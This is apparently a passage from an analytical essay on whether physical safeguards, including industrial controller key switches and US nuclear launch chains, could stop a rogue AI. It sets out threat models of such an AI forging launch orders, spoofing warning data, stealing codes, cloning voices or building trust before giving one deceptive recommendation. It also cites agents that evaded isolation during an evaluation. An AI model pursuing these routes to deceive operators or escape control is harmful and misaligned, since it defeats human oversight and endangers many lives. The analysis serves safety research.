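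The key is a physical input that only sets whether the controller accepts changes. Turning it does not check whether the program already loaded is a good one. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint warning with six other American agencies, advises operators to check the program before they turn the key to Run, because doing so locks in whatever is loaded. An operator rushing to secure a compromised controller could therefore lock in the attacker's program.

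### How often operators leave the key in the safe position

A physical safeguard such as a key switch protects only while it is in its safe position. Unlike a relief valve, it needs someone to walk out and reset it after each maintenance job, and busy staff might forget or put it off.

After the Triton attack, Schneider Electric warned customers to leave the key at Program only while configuring the controller, according to Security Affairs' *Triton malware was developed by Iran and used to target Saudi Arabia*. (The security company FireEye later linked the attack to a research institute in Moscow instead.) The FBI and its partners were still giving much the same advice in July 2026, which suggests that many operators had not followed it. The trade magazine Efficient Plant wrote in 2024 that maintenance teams routinely leave the key at Program or Remote for convenience.

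No survey or inspection report from 2025 or 2026 seems to put a number on "routinely." The nearest available figures are about connections. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) found about 134,000 hosts (machines with their own internet address) running industrial control services on the open internet in early 2026, up roughly 4% from 2024. Such counts need care, because Cheek found that those for one brand overstated the number of sites by about half and included decoys set up by researchers to attract attackers. They also cannot show where anyone's key is or whether anyone has broken in. They do show that the total has not fallen despite years of advice to disconnect.

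Dragos recommends programming the controller to raise an alarm whenever the key is turned away from the Run position. This is sensible and inexpensive, but Petro Rabigh already had such alerts.

### The reply that such attacks are rare

Defenders of isolation can reply that Stuxnet and Triton required the resources of states, and that most isolated systems have no known breach.

There is good evidence that these attacks took substantial resources. Symantec estimated that Stuxnet took five to ten core developers about six months and required the plant's design schematics, according to iTnews' *Stuxnet dissected*. Langner says the attackers must have tested it on a working set of centrifuges containing real uranium gas. Triton worked only on the controller model and software version installed at Petro Rabigh, and a Schneider Electric director said its makers had "unlimited resources", E&E News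 reports.

Langner does not expect later attackers to spend as much as Stuxnet's developers did. He estimates that well over half of its development cost went on hiding it, which attackers who want open destruction could skip. Power stations and chemical plants also buy similar equipment from a handful of suppliers, so an attack that works at one may work at many. But Triton and the intrusions in the FBI's warning all came in over network connections, which is some evidence in favour of air gaps, since attackers seem to prefer plants without them.

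The lack of known breaches is weaker evidence. Someone submitted the first version of Stuxnet to a public virus-checking service in 2007, but nobody identified it as malware for six years. Most isolated systems have also probably never faced a determined attacker, so we can't tell from their clean records how they would cope with one.

An AI could do much of the programming and read the equipment manuals, but it could not so easily get a hall of test centrifuges or a contractor's site pass. Isolation by software alone is a weaker barrier. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart during an evaluation found a way to communicate, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported for the research group METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

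An outside AI would need someone to carry its program across a real air gap. To guard against this, *Restoring Trust* recommends making people check storage devices in and out at a kiosk. But a virus scan at the kiosk would have missed the 2007 version of Stuxnet, because the malware looked like an ordinary project file for the plant's controllers.

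## From launch order to nuclear detonation

The protection a missile crew's launch keys give depends on what happens when someone turns them. The United States publishes enough about its land-based missiles for an outsider to trace an order from the president to the warhead and examine each part along the way.

The missile is the Minuteman III, an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) that entered service in 1970. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, describes the layout in *ICBM Modernization* (2025). The Air Force keeps 400 missiles in 450 underground silos. Hardened cables connect the silos to 45 underground launch centres, each staffed day and night by two officers. Each centre controls ten silos, and nobody works in the silos.

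| Stage | Physical part | Block or input? |
|---|---|---|
| The president gives the order | A card with identification codes | Input |
| Officers check the order | Sealed codes in a safe with two locks | Neither: the codes help officers recognise a false order |
| Two launch centres send the command | Four keys | Input |
| The missile unlocks | A coded lock | Opens to a message that contains the secret code |
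| The missile ignites | A safety pin | Block, but normally not in place |
| Firing energy reaches the detonators | Two strong links | Block the energy, but open to set patterns of pulses |

### From the president to the launch crew

Only the president can order the United States to use nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) dates this policy to 1948 and notes that the Department of Defense reaffirmed it in 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president confers with military leaders, chooses a war plan from a book in a briefcase that an aide always keeps nearby, and proves his identity with codes from a card called the "biscuit". The order then goes to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of nuclear forces. Military leaders can advise against the order, but nobody else has to agree to it, so the two-person rule does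 not apply to the president's decision.

The president's codes reportedly exist only in physical form, according to Borja (2019), in *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing in the U.S. ICBM*. This protects them from remote theft, because a program cannot copy codes from a computer that does not hold them. But anyone who had read the codes could use them without the card that carries them. Presidents have also not always kept the card secure. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his codes for months, Knight-Boyle writes, and after a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, the FBI recovered Reagan's from a hospital bin.

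Strategic Command sends the order as a coded message of fewer than 200 characters, which can reach the launch centres by telephone, satellite or radio. The two officers in each centre compare a code in the message with one in a sealed packet. The packet is in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one of them. If the codes match, each officer inserts a key into the control panel, and both turn their keys at the same moment. The slots are too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in a second launch centre has to do the same, so a launch normally takes four people and four keys.

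This arrangement makes it very hard for one rogue officer to launch anything. It also lets the crews detect a forged order, as long as the forger does not have the codes.

### What turning the keys does

Turning the keys makes equipment in the launch centre send a command by cable to the missile's silo, which may be miles away, and electronics there carry it out. The keys have no mechanical link to the missile. The Air Force regularly tests this system with simulated launches, which, as Borja explains, exercise the electronics of a missile in its silo up to ignition.

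The launch key is therefore a physical input, like the start button in a modern car. An AI cannot turn the key, but it would not need to if it could insert a valid command somewhere between the key and the missile. How well the key protects against an AI depends on how hard that would be.

The Air Force already has one way to launch the missiles without the keys in the underground launch centres. If an attack destroyed the centres, officers on an aircraft could send the launch command to the silos by radio. Normally, the launch centres block this route by continuously transmitting a signal that inhibits commands from the aircraft. Unlike a relief valve, which works without a signal, this protection against false radio commands lapses when the launch centres can no longer transmit.

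### The 2010 outage in Wyoming

On 23 October 2010, the five launch centres of a squadron in Wyoming lost contact with all 50 of their missiles. The officers' screens showed only that the missiles were "down". Security cameras at the silos confirmed that none had launched, and the crews regained contact after about 45 minutes.

Bruce Blair thought this was more dangerous than the Air Force admitted. He had been a Minuteman launch officer in Montana in the 1970s, had since studied launch safeguards for Congress and the Pentagon, and had helped found Global Zero, a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons. He pointed out in Time that November that the crews had lost the ability to detect and cancel an unauthorised launch command. A rogue crew might have sent such a command just before the blackout. Somebody might also have sent one during the blackout, by transmitting to the silos' backup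 radio receivers or splicing into the thousands of miles of cable between the silos and the launch centres. The Air Force monitors air pressure inside the cables to detect a break, but Blair called this system "notoriously unreliable".

Borja makes the same point about the radio. The launch centres could not send their inhibiting signal during the outage, so they could not have stopped a successful imitation of the aircraft's command.

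Blair called this a remote, worst-case scenario and acknowledged that the Pentagon dismissed it as implausible. A forger would also have needed the right unlock codes, which few people can see, but Blair replied that codes had leaked before. In 1993, unauthorised people aboard an airborne command post had access to the code book because its custodian had mishandled it. Blair also could not rule out help from a corrupt insider. The missiles are aimed at the open ocean in peacetime, but he said an intruder could change that with a few keystrokes.

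His accounts differ on how much time there would have been. In 2010 he wrote that the crews would have had about 30 minutes to cancel a false command before the missiles fired. In *Why nuclear weapons can be hacked*, a 2017 Gulf News article, he wrote that the missiles would fire instantly on receiving a short stream of code, whatever its source. He may have had different kinds of command in mind. The difference matters because a working launch centre could stop a launch within half an hour.

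Air Force investigators traced the 2010 outage to a badly seated circuit card in one launch centre's computer, though early reports, such as Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010), mentioned a power failure. The five centres take turns to communicate, and the loose card jammed the channel for all of them. A similar fault had occurred in 1998. According to the official report on the 2010 outage, some of the fixes recommended after the 1998 fault had never been made, and they might have prevented or shortened the outage. In 2011 the Air Force spent more than $10 million on equipment to detect such jams and keep the cards in place.

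One official told reporters that the outage was "not that big of a deal", and another said that the president's ability had never decreased. They were mainly talking about whether the United States could still launch its missiles, while Blair was worried about whether anyone could still have stopped a launch.

The outage is good evidence that the safeguards between the key and the missile depend on working electronics, since one loose card disabled several of them for 50 missiles at once. But it doesn't show that anyone could have produced a valid launch command. Borja, who takes the cyber threat seriously, writes that none of the weaknesses she lists would let an attacker retarget and launch a missile. She adds that an attacker with help from inside the missile force would face much lower barriers, and that the insider might not know they were helping.

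President Obama ordered investigators to look for other weaknesses. According to Gulf News, officials involved told Blair that the silos had internet connections through which hackers could have shut down the missiles' guidance systems, disabling the missiles for days or weeks. If so, Goldstein and Salib's statement that these weapons "are not networked" was not always true. But the reported flaw would have let an attacker disable missiles, not launch them. The investigation's conclusions remain classified, so outsiders cannot check whether it found anything worse.

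Of the two routes that Blair feared, radio is more open than cable to an AI acting alone in the strict sense, because somebody has to dig up a cable to splice into it. Software might control a suitable radio transmitter, but a radio command also needs the codes and a moment when the launch centres are not blocking it.

### The pin that does block a launch

When a launch centre loses contact with its missiles, Air Force procedure is to send security teams to every affected silo to insert a safety pin that physically prevents the missile from arming and launching. Blair wrote that the teams in Wyoming could not have reached all 50 silos within his 30-minute window.

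Maintenance teams also use pins or manual switches while they work on a missile. Even a genuine presidential order with correct codes would not launch the missile until somebody went to the silo and removed the pin or reset the switch. The argument about physical triggers depends on parts like these, because an attacker who controlled every computer and knew every code still could not launch the missile.

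But the Air Force normally leaves the pins out. The silos are far apart and have no crews, and Borja estimates that removing a launch-inhibiting device from each one would take minutes to hours, depending on how many people were available. Missiles from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and the United States wants to be able to launch its own before they land. Borja describes this as a conflict between safety and availability. Several experts have proposed a simple key switch at each missile, which would stay in the safe position in peacetime.

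Blair wanted the missiles off high alert for much the same reason. Other analysts, whom the Congressional Research Service cites without endorsing, reply that a prompt launch option is not inherently dangerous. They argue that it strengthens deterrence and that a president can always wait for better information.

The pins are missing by deliberate choice, unlike the key switches at Petro Rabigh, which were neglected. The government could reverse that choice with existing technology. Unless it does, the missiles depend on codes and electronics rather than on a metal pin.

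### Permissive action links

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from arming or launching until it receives the right code. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, lists it among the measures against deliberate unauthorised use. It is meant to stop someone who has access to the weapon but no authority to use it, such as a thief or a rogue officer.

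The earliest versions were mechanical combination locks, some of which blocked the cavity through which the nuclear material had to move. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, partly out of concern that an ally's army might seize them. Later versions were electromechanical switches that allowed only a few wrong attempts. Without such a limit, a computer program could open a lock with a six-digit code by trying all million possibilities, but with only ten attempts it would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success.

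Not every American weapon has every device of this kind. For long-range missiles and bombers, the handbook describes coded control of the whole system. A land-based missile crew cannot launch without a code that is sent to them only after the president has authorised an attack. Four officers who conspired to turn their keys without an order would still lack this code, so it is a better safeguard against the crews than the keys are.

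Unlike a physical key, a code is information that can be sent over a wire, so a program that steals it has the same code a general has. The code protects only as long as it stays secret, and the fact that software has no hands doesn't show that it will.

Accounts also differ on how carefully the Air Force once treated these codes. Blair said that until 1977 the Air Force set the unlock code for the Minuteman force to eight zeros, because commanders feared that the real codes might not be available in a war. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. Both statements could be true, since the United States has never fired a Minuteman in war.

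After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had physical control of the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile, which was on its territory. It did not have operational control, because the weapons depended on coded locks and a command system that Russia controlled. An AI that stole launch codes would still lack physical control of the weapons.

### Strong links

A strong link guards against accidental detonation, such as when a crash leaves a nuclear bomb in a burning aircraft. The heat could melt the insulation on the bomb's wires, so that bare wires touch and stray current reaches the detonators. Designers therefore put the parts that set off the explosion behind a barrier that blocks electricity. The strong link is a gateway in this barrier that stays shut until it receives a particular sequence of pulses.

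Kenderdine's *A Unidirectional Rotary Solenoid as Applied to Stronglinks* describes a version from Sandia National Laboratories, which designs these parts. Energy crosses the barrier through a transformer, a device that uses a magnetic field to pass electrical power between two coils. The designers split the transformer in half, with one half on each side of the barrier, and put a metal disk in the gap. The disk blocks the magnetic field except at a few small windows. When the right pulses arrive, the disk turns until the windows line up with the transformer, and energy can pass. Because no wire crosses the barrier, lightning cannot travel through it along a wire.

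*The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Mueller, Spray and Cooper, 1992) compares the lock on the disk to a maze. Each step has two choices, A and B, which might be a short pulse and a long one. A correct pulse advances the mechanism one step, but a single wrong pulse jams it. On most models, somebody then has to reach the device and reset it by hand.

A typical pattern has 24 steps. If each pulse is A or B at random, the chance of matching the whole pattern is

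(1/2)²⁴ = 1/16,777,216,

or about 1 in 16.8 million. The lock will probably jam long before the end. A random source has a 1 in 2 chance of getting past the first step and only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting past the tenth. Because the mechanism jams, the damaged wiring gets one attempt rather than an endless series of them.

The official standard limits the risk of a premature nuclear explosion to one in a million per accident. Each weapon normally has two strong links with different patterns. Two random, independent sequences of 24 pulses would match both patterns about once in 280 trillion attempts. That figure is not a realistic estimate of the risk, because accidents are not really random and the same fire may damage the wiring to both links.

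Mueller and her or his colleagues' main concern was this last point.

A damaged circuit may tend to repeat one pulse or alternate between the two, depending on its wiring layout, and nobody can predict these tendencies for every part of a weapon. As Mueller and colleagues explain, engineers therefore choose irregular patterns, which such a circuit is less likely to produce than a random source is. They want 1 in 16.8 million, the odds of a random match, to be the worst case rather than the average. Some tendencies could still make a match more likely. For example, most patterns contain twelve pulses of each kind, and a source that always sent twelve of each, in random order, would match such a pattern about 1 time in 2.7 million.

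The strong link is paired with a weak link, a part that the weapon needs in order to explode, such as a capacitor. The weak link fails at a fairly low temperature, so in a fierce fire it should fail before the strong link does, leaving the weapon unable to explode.

This arithmetic does not apply to an intruder who knows the pattern. Mueller and colleagues write that the pattern is usually fixed and unclassified, and Kenderdine writes that strong links are "used strictly for safety purposes". A person or program that knew the pattern and could send pulses down the right line would open the link on the first attempt. Like a motorized valve, the strong link is in the path of the energy but opens on command, so it works as a physical block against a fire but not against an informed attacker.

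One of the two links opens only after sensors detect the motion of a real flight, a condition that is harder to fake. This should keep a warhead from exploding in its silo whatever a computer does. But the link would also open if a forged command launched the missile, because the missile would fly the same way as it would on a genuine order. The main protection against a forged launch comes earlier, from the codes and the crews' chance to cancel.

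### Submarines and the second source

A submarine's crew lives alongside its missiles, so an intruder has no long buried cable to splice into. The captain and the executive officer must agree that an order is valid, and the weapons officer must confirm the launch. Some of the keys are in safes that nobody on board can open until the combination arrives with the order. An outside attacker would therefore have to forge the order.

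In the 1990s, a Pentagon-led investigation found an unprotected electronic back door into the network that the Navy used to broadcast launch orders. Blair, who learned of it from interviews with military officials, wrote that it could have given hackers control of a key radio transmitter in Maine that served submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy responded by changing its procedures so that crews would accept an unexpected launch order only if they could verify it through a second source.

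Controlling the transmitter would not have been enough to send a valid order, which also needs the right codes. But the Navy was worried enough to overhaul the system, which suggests that it did not want to rely on the codes alone.

The second source is a rule rather than a physical part, and its value depends on how independent the two sources are. If an attacker has a 1 in 100 chance of taking over each source, the chance of taking over both is 1 in 10,000 when they are independent, but still 1 in 100 when both run through the same computer.

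The delay from an extra check is also less risky for submarines than for silos. The Congressional Research Service notes that submarine missiles might survive an attack on US territory, which would let a president wait before responding. Missiles in silos might not survive.

### Replacing old parts with software

Borja disagrees with the Air Force officers who, like Rossi on the floppy disks, have often said that the age of their equipment protects it. Floppy disks make an attack harder, because they hold little data and computers do not automatically run programs from them, but criminals distributed the first ransomware on floppy disks in 1989. In 2008 a computer worm reached the Pentagon's secret and top-secret networks despite their isolation, probably because an authorised user plugged in an infected USB drive.

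Age does seem to make the warheads themselves harder to hack. HSToday reports that officials at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which produces American warheads, think current weapons are so old that they contain little information technology at risk. Newer designs, due to enter the stockpile after 2030, may contain more.

The Air Force is also replacing its Minuteman III missiles with Sentinel, which GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026) describes as "software-intensive". In February 2026 the Air Force and its contractor had still not settled the software design, and the first flight had slipped by about four years, to March 2028. Defense Daily's *GAO* reports that GAO's latest annual review of weapon programmes found continuing design problems. The U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence* nevertheless gives the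 early 2030s as the target for a first working capability. Because of the delays, Minuteman III may have to stay in service until 2050.

GAO criticizes the software for being late, which does not make it insecure. The unfinished design may even be an opportunity, because engineers who want a physical block in each silo could still ask for one now. Borja cites a survey of safety-critical systems which found that most errors are introduced during design but found only in later testing, when they cost more to fix.

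A 2018 GAO report gives some reason to worry about how well the military builds secure software. It found that testers using fairly simple tools had taken control of new weapon systems and mostly avoided detection. The study included nuclear systems, but GAO did not say which weapons the testers had taken over.

The network that carries launch orders is also getting new parts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), it consists of about 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and will cost an estimated $154 billion to sustain and modernise from 2025 through 2034. The Pentagon wants to use more commercial technology, which can save money. But Borja warns that buyers often know little about how a commercial part was made, and that a malicious feature inside a chip is almost impossible to find.

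In tests in 2015, new terminals for sending and receiving nuclear orders sometimes lost or corrupted emergency messages, even though no one was attacking them. Such a fault is more likely to stop a genuine launch than to cause a false one, because a garbled order should fail the crew's check.

Congress requires a yearly assessment of how well the command network would withstand a cyberattack, and it has ordered a separate review of anything that could lead to unauthorised or inadvertent use. In January 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general also opened an audit to assess whether the military has effectively reduced the cyber risks to its high-risk nuclear command systems (Department of War Office of Inspector General, *Project Announcement*, 2026). Opening an audit does not mean that anyone has found a flaw, only that the inspector general is not assuming the risks have been effectively reduced.

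### Other nuclear states

In *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, Unal and Lewis (2018) found very little public information on any nuclear state except the United States, so it is unclear whether other states have equivalents of the American locks, keys and pins. The United States helped France with coded locks in the 1970s and offered the technology to the Soviet Union, but refused a Chinese request in the 1990s. American officials believe that Pakistan has developed its own version.

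Unal and Lewis also report that critics faulted Britain for using Windows XP, an outdated operating system, on its nuclear-armed submarines. The Ministry of Defence replied that its systems were up to date. The use of old software does not show that someone outside the submarine could launch a missile, because that depends on what the software controls.

Russia has gone furthest in removing people from the weapon itself. According to Unal and Lewis, it has developed an autonomous submarine that can carry nuclear weapons. The submarine has no crew to compare codes, open a safe or turn a key at the last moment. Russia could still require officers on shore to turn keys before the submarine attacks, but turning them would only send it a message.

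## Deceiving the people authorised to act

If a crew still has to turn a key, an AI that cannot turn it could try to get the crew to do so. Officers and plant operators act on orders and readings that mostly reach them through computers. A program that controlled those computers might lead them to act in good faith on false information, without bribes or threats. The AI would then have acted alone in the wide sense, because nobody had knowingly helped it.

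According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, every country whose arrangements are known has a human chain of command between the leader's decision and the nuclear weapons. But these people depend on machines for information. Borja and Ramana (2018), in *The argument from cyberspace for eliminating nuclear weapons*, point out that computers connect the American warning satellites and radars to the president, who may have less than 10 minutes to decide whether to launch.

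People in such a chain can go wrong in three ways, which a plant with a dangerous valve also illustrates:

- **A forged order.** The operator receives an instruction to open the valve, apparently from the supervisor, who never gave it.
- **A false picture.** The supervisor really does order the valve open, but only because a gauge shows a pressure that doesn't exist.
- **Bad advice.** The gauge is right, but the plant's software recommends opening the wrong valve and the supervisor trusts it.

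Codes and signatures protect only against forged orders. If a president orders an attack because of false warnings, the codes will be genuine and will pass every officer's check.

### Forged orders

The best-known recent forgery cost the British engineering firm Arup about US$25 million. In early 2024, an employee in its Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer. The employee suspected fraud, but was reassured by a video call in which the fraudsters had faked the financial officer and several colleagues. The employee then sent the money in 15 transfers.

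Impostors have since tried this on governments. In July 2025 the US State Department warned its diplomats that someone using an AI-generated voice had posed as Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contacted at least three foreign ministers. The attempts reportedly failed. According to AI Frontiers, faked images and videos have misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers.

Most people cannot reliably tell a fake voice from a real one. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) compared 1,768 listeners with 472 who had taken a similar test in 2021. The newer group recognised 71.2% of the fakes, compared with 72.9% in 2021, but only 61.3% of those made with commercial services. Guessing would get 50%. Accuracy on genuine recordings fell more, from 72.7% to 64.1%, because people have become more suspicious of all voices.

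Copies of a particular person's voice are even harder to detect. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker's about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they were right only about 60% of the time. Training doesn't seem to help much, since people in another experiment who heard examples of fakes beforehand did only slightly better. A forger also needs little recorded speech. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) cites an experiment in which three seconds were enough for an 85% match.

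These experiments may understate how well people would do at work. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) points out that most of them use short clips without context. An officer who takes a call also knows whether the request is strange and whether the caller should be asleep. But a forger can write a script that explains away a strange request, as the talk of a secret transaction did at Arup.

Being more suspicious would not help much either. Suppose that 1 call in 100 is fake and that an officer does as well as the average listener in the 2026 test. Out of 10,000 calls, the officer would catch 71 of the 100 fakes but would also reject about 3,550 of the 9,900 genuine calls. Only about 2% of the rejected calls would be fake, and no organisation could work like that for long. Detection software did much better in the same test, with 94.5% accuracy, but its accuracy was only about 84% on the most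 difficult kinds of fake.

Defenders of the human step can reply that a launch crew is harder to deceive than an accounts department. I think this is true of nuclear launch orders, more because of the code than the training. A forger who perfectly imitates the president's voice but lacks the code in the crew's safe gains almost nothing.

A call-back is a cheaper defence of the same kind. Someone who receives an unusual order hangs up and rings the superior on a number they already had. The forger must then control the telephone line as well as imitate the voice. If the Arup employee had called back, the fraud would probably have failed.

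The reply is weaker outside the launch centre. A technician whose boss rings to ask them to remove a safety pin, or a night-shift operator who gets a call about a valve, may have no code to verify the request and may feel awkward about ringing back. People in such jobs control many of the physical triggers that matter, and a site that has never needed call-backs might not have a procedure for them.

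### What a second person adds

The two-person rule requires two authorised people to take part in a critical action, which makes it a good defence against a single rogue officer. Its effectiveness against deception depends on whether the same forgery would fool both people.

Say that each officer wrongly accepts a forged order 5% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both accept it is

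0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025,

or 0.25%. The second officer has made the forgery 20 times less likely to succeed.

Now suppose that both officers read the order on the same screen, and that 4% of forgeries are good enough to fool anyone who relies on that screen. Call this shared part *c*. In the remaining 96% of cases, each officer makes an independent mistake with probability *q*. Each officer's total error rate is still 5%, so

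*c* + (1 − *c*)*q* = 0.05, which gives *q* = 0.01/0.96 ≈ 0.0104.

Both officers accept the forgery if it is one of the 4% that fool everyone, or if it isn't but they both make a mistake anyway:

*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*² = 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0104² ≈ 0.0401.

That is about 4.0%, compared with 5% for one officer alone. The second officer hardly helps, even though each officer is as careful as before.

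Adding more people does not solve this. A Minuteman launch normally takes four officers. If their mistakes were independent, they would let through 1 forgery in 160,000, but with the shared screen they would still let through 4.0% of forgeries, because *P* can never fall below *c*. A second person therefore helps most when they have a separate source of information, as the Navy's submarine crews do for unexpected launch orders. The Arup employee saw several familiar faces on the call, but they all came from the same fraudsters, so they were only one source.

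Extra checks also block more genuine orders. If each of two officers wrongly rejects a genuine order 5% of the time, independently, the order will fail 9.75% of the time. A chemical plant can usually tolerate that, since keeping a valve shut for another hour is rarely a disaster, but a military that wants to be able to launch within minutes will be less willing to accept it.

### The false warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

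Nobody has published a case of an attacker making a warning system report a nuclear attack that wasn't happening. But these systems have produced false warnings without an attacker, and the people who saw the warnings had to decide whether they were real.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian headquarters that watches for missiles, showed a huge Soviet attack. A National Security Archive release puts it at 1,400 missiles. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that it had all the features of an attempt to destroy command centres, bombers and missiles together, and did not look like a local glitch.

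Missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015), satellite data failed to confirm the attack after six minutes.

The missiles on NORAD's display were simulated. Officials told reporters that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. Software for testing NORAD's computers had somehow got into the live display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure.

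Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the false alarms of 1980 to President Carter in a memo, the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). A small computer at NORAD sent routine messages to the other command centres, in which a row of zeros meant that no missiles were coming. The alarms occurred when the computer began inserting random 2s. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, although it could not get the chip to fail again in tests.

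On 3 June, Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2 missiles, then 200, and later 2,020. Within two minutes, the command had sent its bomber crews to start their engines. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screen also showed 200 missiles. Soon afterwards it showed 220 that had supposedly already landed, which the staff had reason to doubt because the Pentagon had not been hit.

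NORAD's own screens stayed clear because its data arrived by a different route. The duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning, since the displays that showed the missile count also showed that the radars and satellites were detecting nothing. It still took 33 minutes to end the alert. Three days later the fault came back despite a software fix, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

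On one of these nights, a false alarm nearly reached the president. The national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, got a call at three in the morning about 250 Soviet missiles, and a second call raised the number to 2,200. He was a minute away from calling Carter, who would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation, when his aide William Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive places this in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems a little more likely to me, because Odom described listening in on the June warning conference as "eerie".

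Brown's remedies relied on separate sources of information. He had NORAD switch to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, and the command centres kept voice lines permanently open so that staff could ask one another what they saw. A dedicated line is still a good check, but the voice on it is weaker evidence than it was in 1980, when no computer could convincingly imitate a duty officer.

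In September 1983, a new Soviet warning system falsely reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, had to judge whether the warning was real. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew the system was relatively untested, so he decided the warning was probably wrong and did not report an attack. Messmer (2025) writes in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that the system had misread sunlight passing through clouds, and that Petrov was officially reprimanded for not following protocol.

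These cases are evidence for keeping people in the chain. Each time, the machines indicated an attack, and someone looked for a reason to doubt the warning and found one. A system that launched automatically on those warnings would have started a war.

These false alarms are less encouraging as evidence about deliberate deception. Petrov's best reason for doubting the alarm was that it showed only five missiles, and an attacker who wanted him to believe it would have shown hundreds. The screens in November 1979 did show an attack of a believable size, but satellite data exposed it as false. An attacker would also have to falsify the satellite and radar data, at the same time and consistently. That is much harder than making one display go wrong, and it gets harder with every sensor that reports through a separate channel.

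The outcome also depended on circumstances. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* argues that a different officer in Petrov's chair might have interpreted five missiles as an attempt to kill the Soviet leadership. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the American alarms might have ended worse during a political crisis, or if the Soviet Union had happened to be testing missiles that night. People can also get used to alarms. Marshall Shulman, an adviser at the State Department, wrote in 1979 that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. Brezhnev had complained to Carter about the danger of a mistaken response. Brown had the opposite worry, that repeated false alarms would make his officers ignore a real one.

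*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI combining all the warning data in the duty officers' place would almost certainly have mistaken the 1979 simulation for a real attack, because a realistic simulation supplies all the data that a real attack would. This argument is persuasive if the AI got its data from the same computer as the screens. But as with the second officer, having a separate source matters more than who reads it, because an AI with its own connection to the satellites could have noticed, as people did, that the satellites had detected nothing.

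### Trusting the wrong advice

Several governments have promised to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes an arrangement that would technically keep this promise, in which computers process all the sensor data without human help and send the leader a confident recommendation, which the leader may accept or refuse. The leader would have no way to judge the recommendation except by relying on the system that produced it.

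People also tend to rely too much on automated advice and to discount evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI.

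People also often reject correct advice. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode an AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, and the advice was correct in about two thirds of those cases. More detailed displays changed how often people followed the AI but did not help them tell good advice from bad. So telling operators to be more sceptical may only replace one kind of error with the other.

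Militaries have made both mistakes with older systems. Messmer notes that American Patriot missile batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 although human operators were in the loop. In 1988 the crew of the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin describe the Vincennes case in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). They also ran one of the few experiments on whether military training helps.

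In one study, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did a task that Horowitz and Kahn had earlier given to the public. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An adviser, presented as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for 702 members of the public of similar age and education.

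This supports the view that trained crews are harder to fool, but I doubt that better judgment about AI explains all of the difference. The public got only 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, while the cadets got 77%, so the public had more reason to take advice. The public also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and the cadets were not yet officers responding to a real alarm.

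However, the cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of the time, against 4.6% for one still in testing). Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, and it would be a sensible habit outside the laboratory. In the experiment, though, the advice was right or wrong at random, so the label was no guide to whether it was correct. Someone who could attach a false test record to a bad system would exploit the cadets' good training.

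A good record can also mislead people. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more errors of this kind with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An AI that wanted to deceive its users could give excellent advice for years and then one bad recommendation on a decision that mattered, a strategy that an experiment lasting a few minutes cannot test for.

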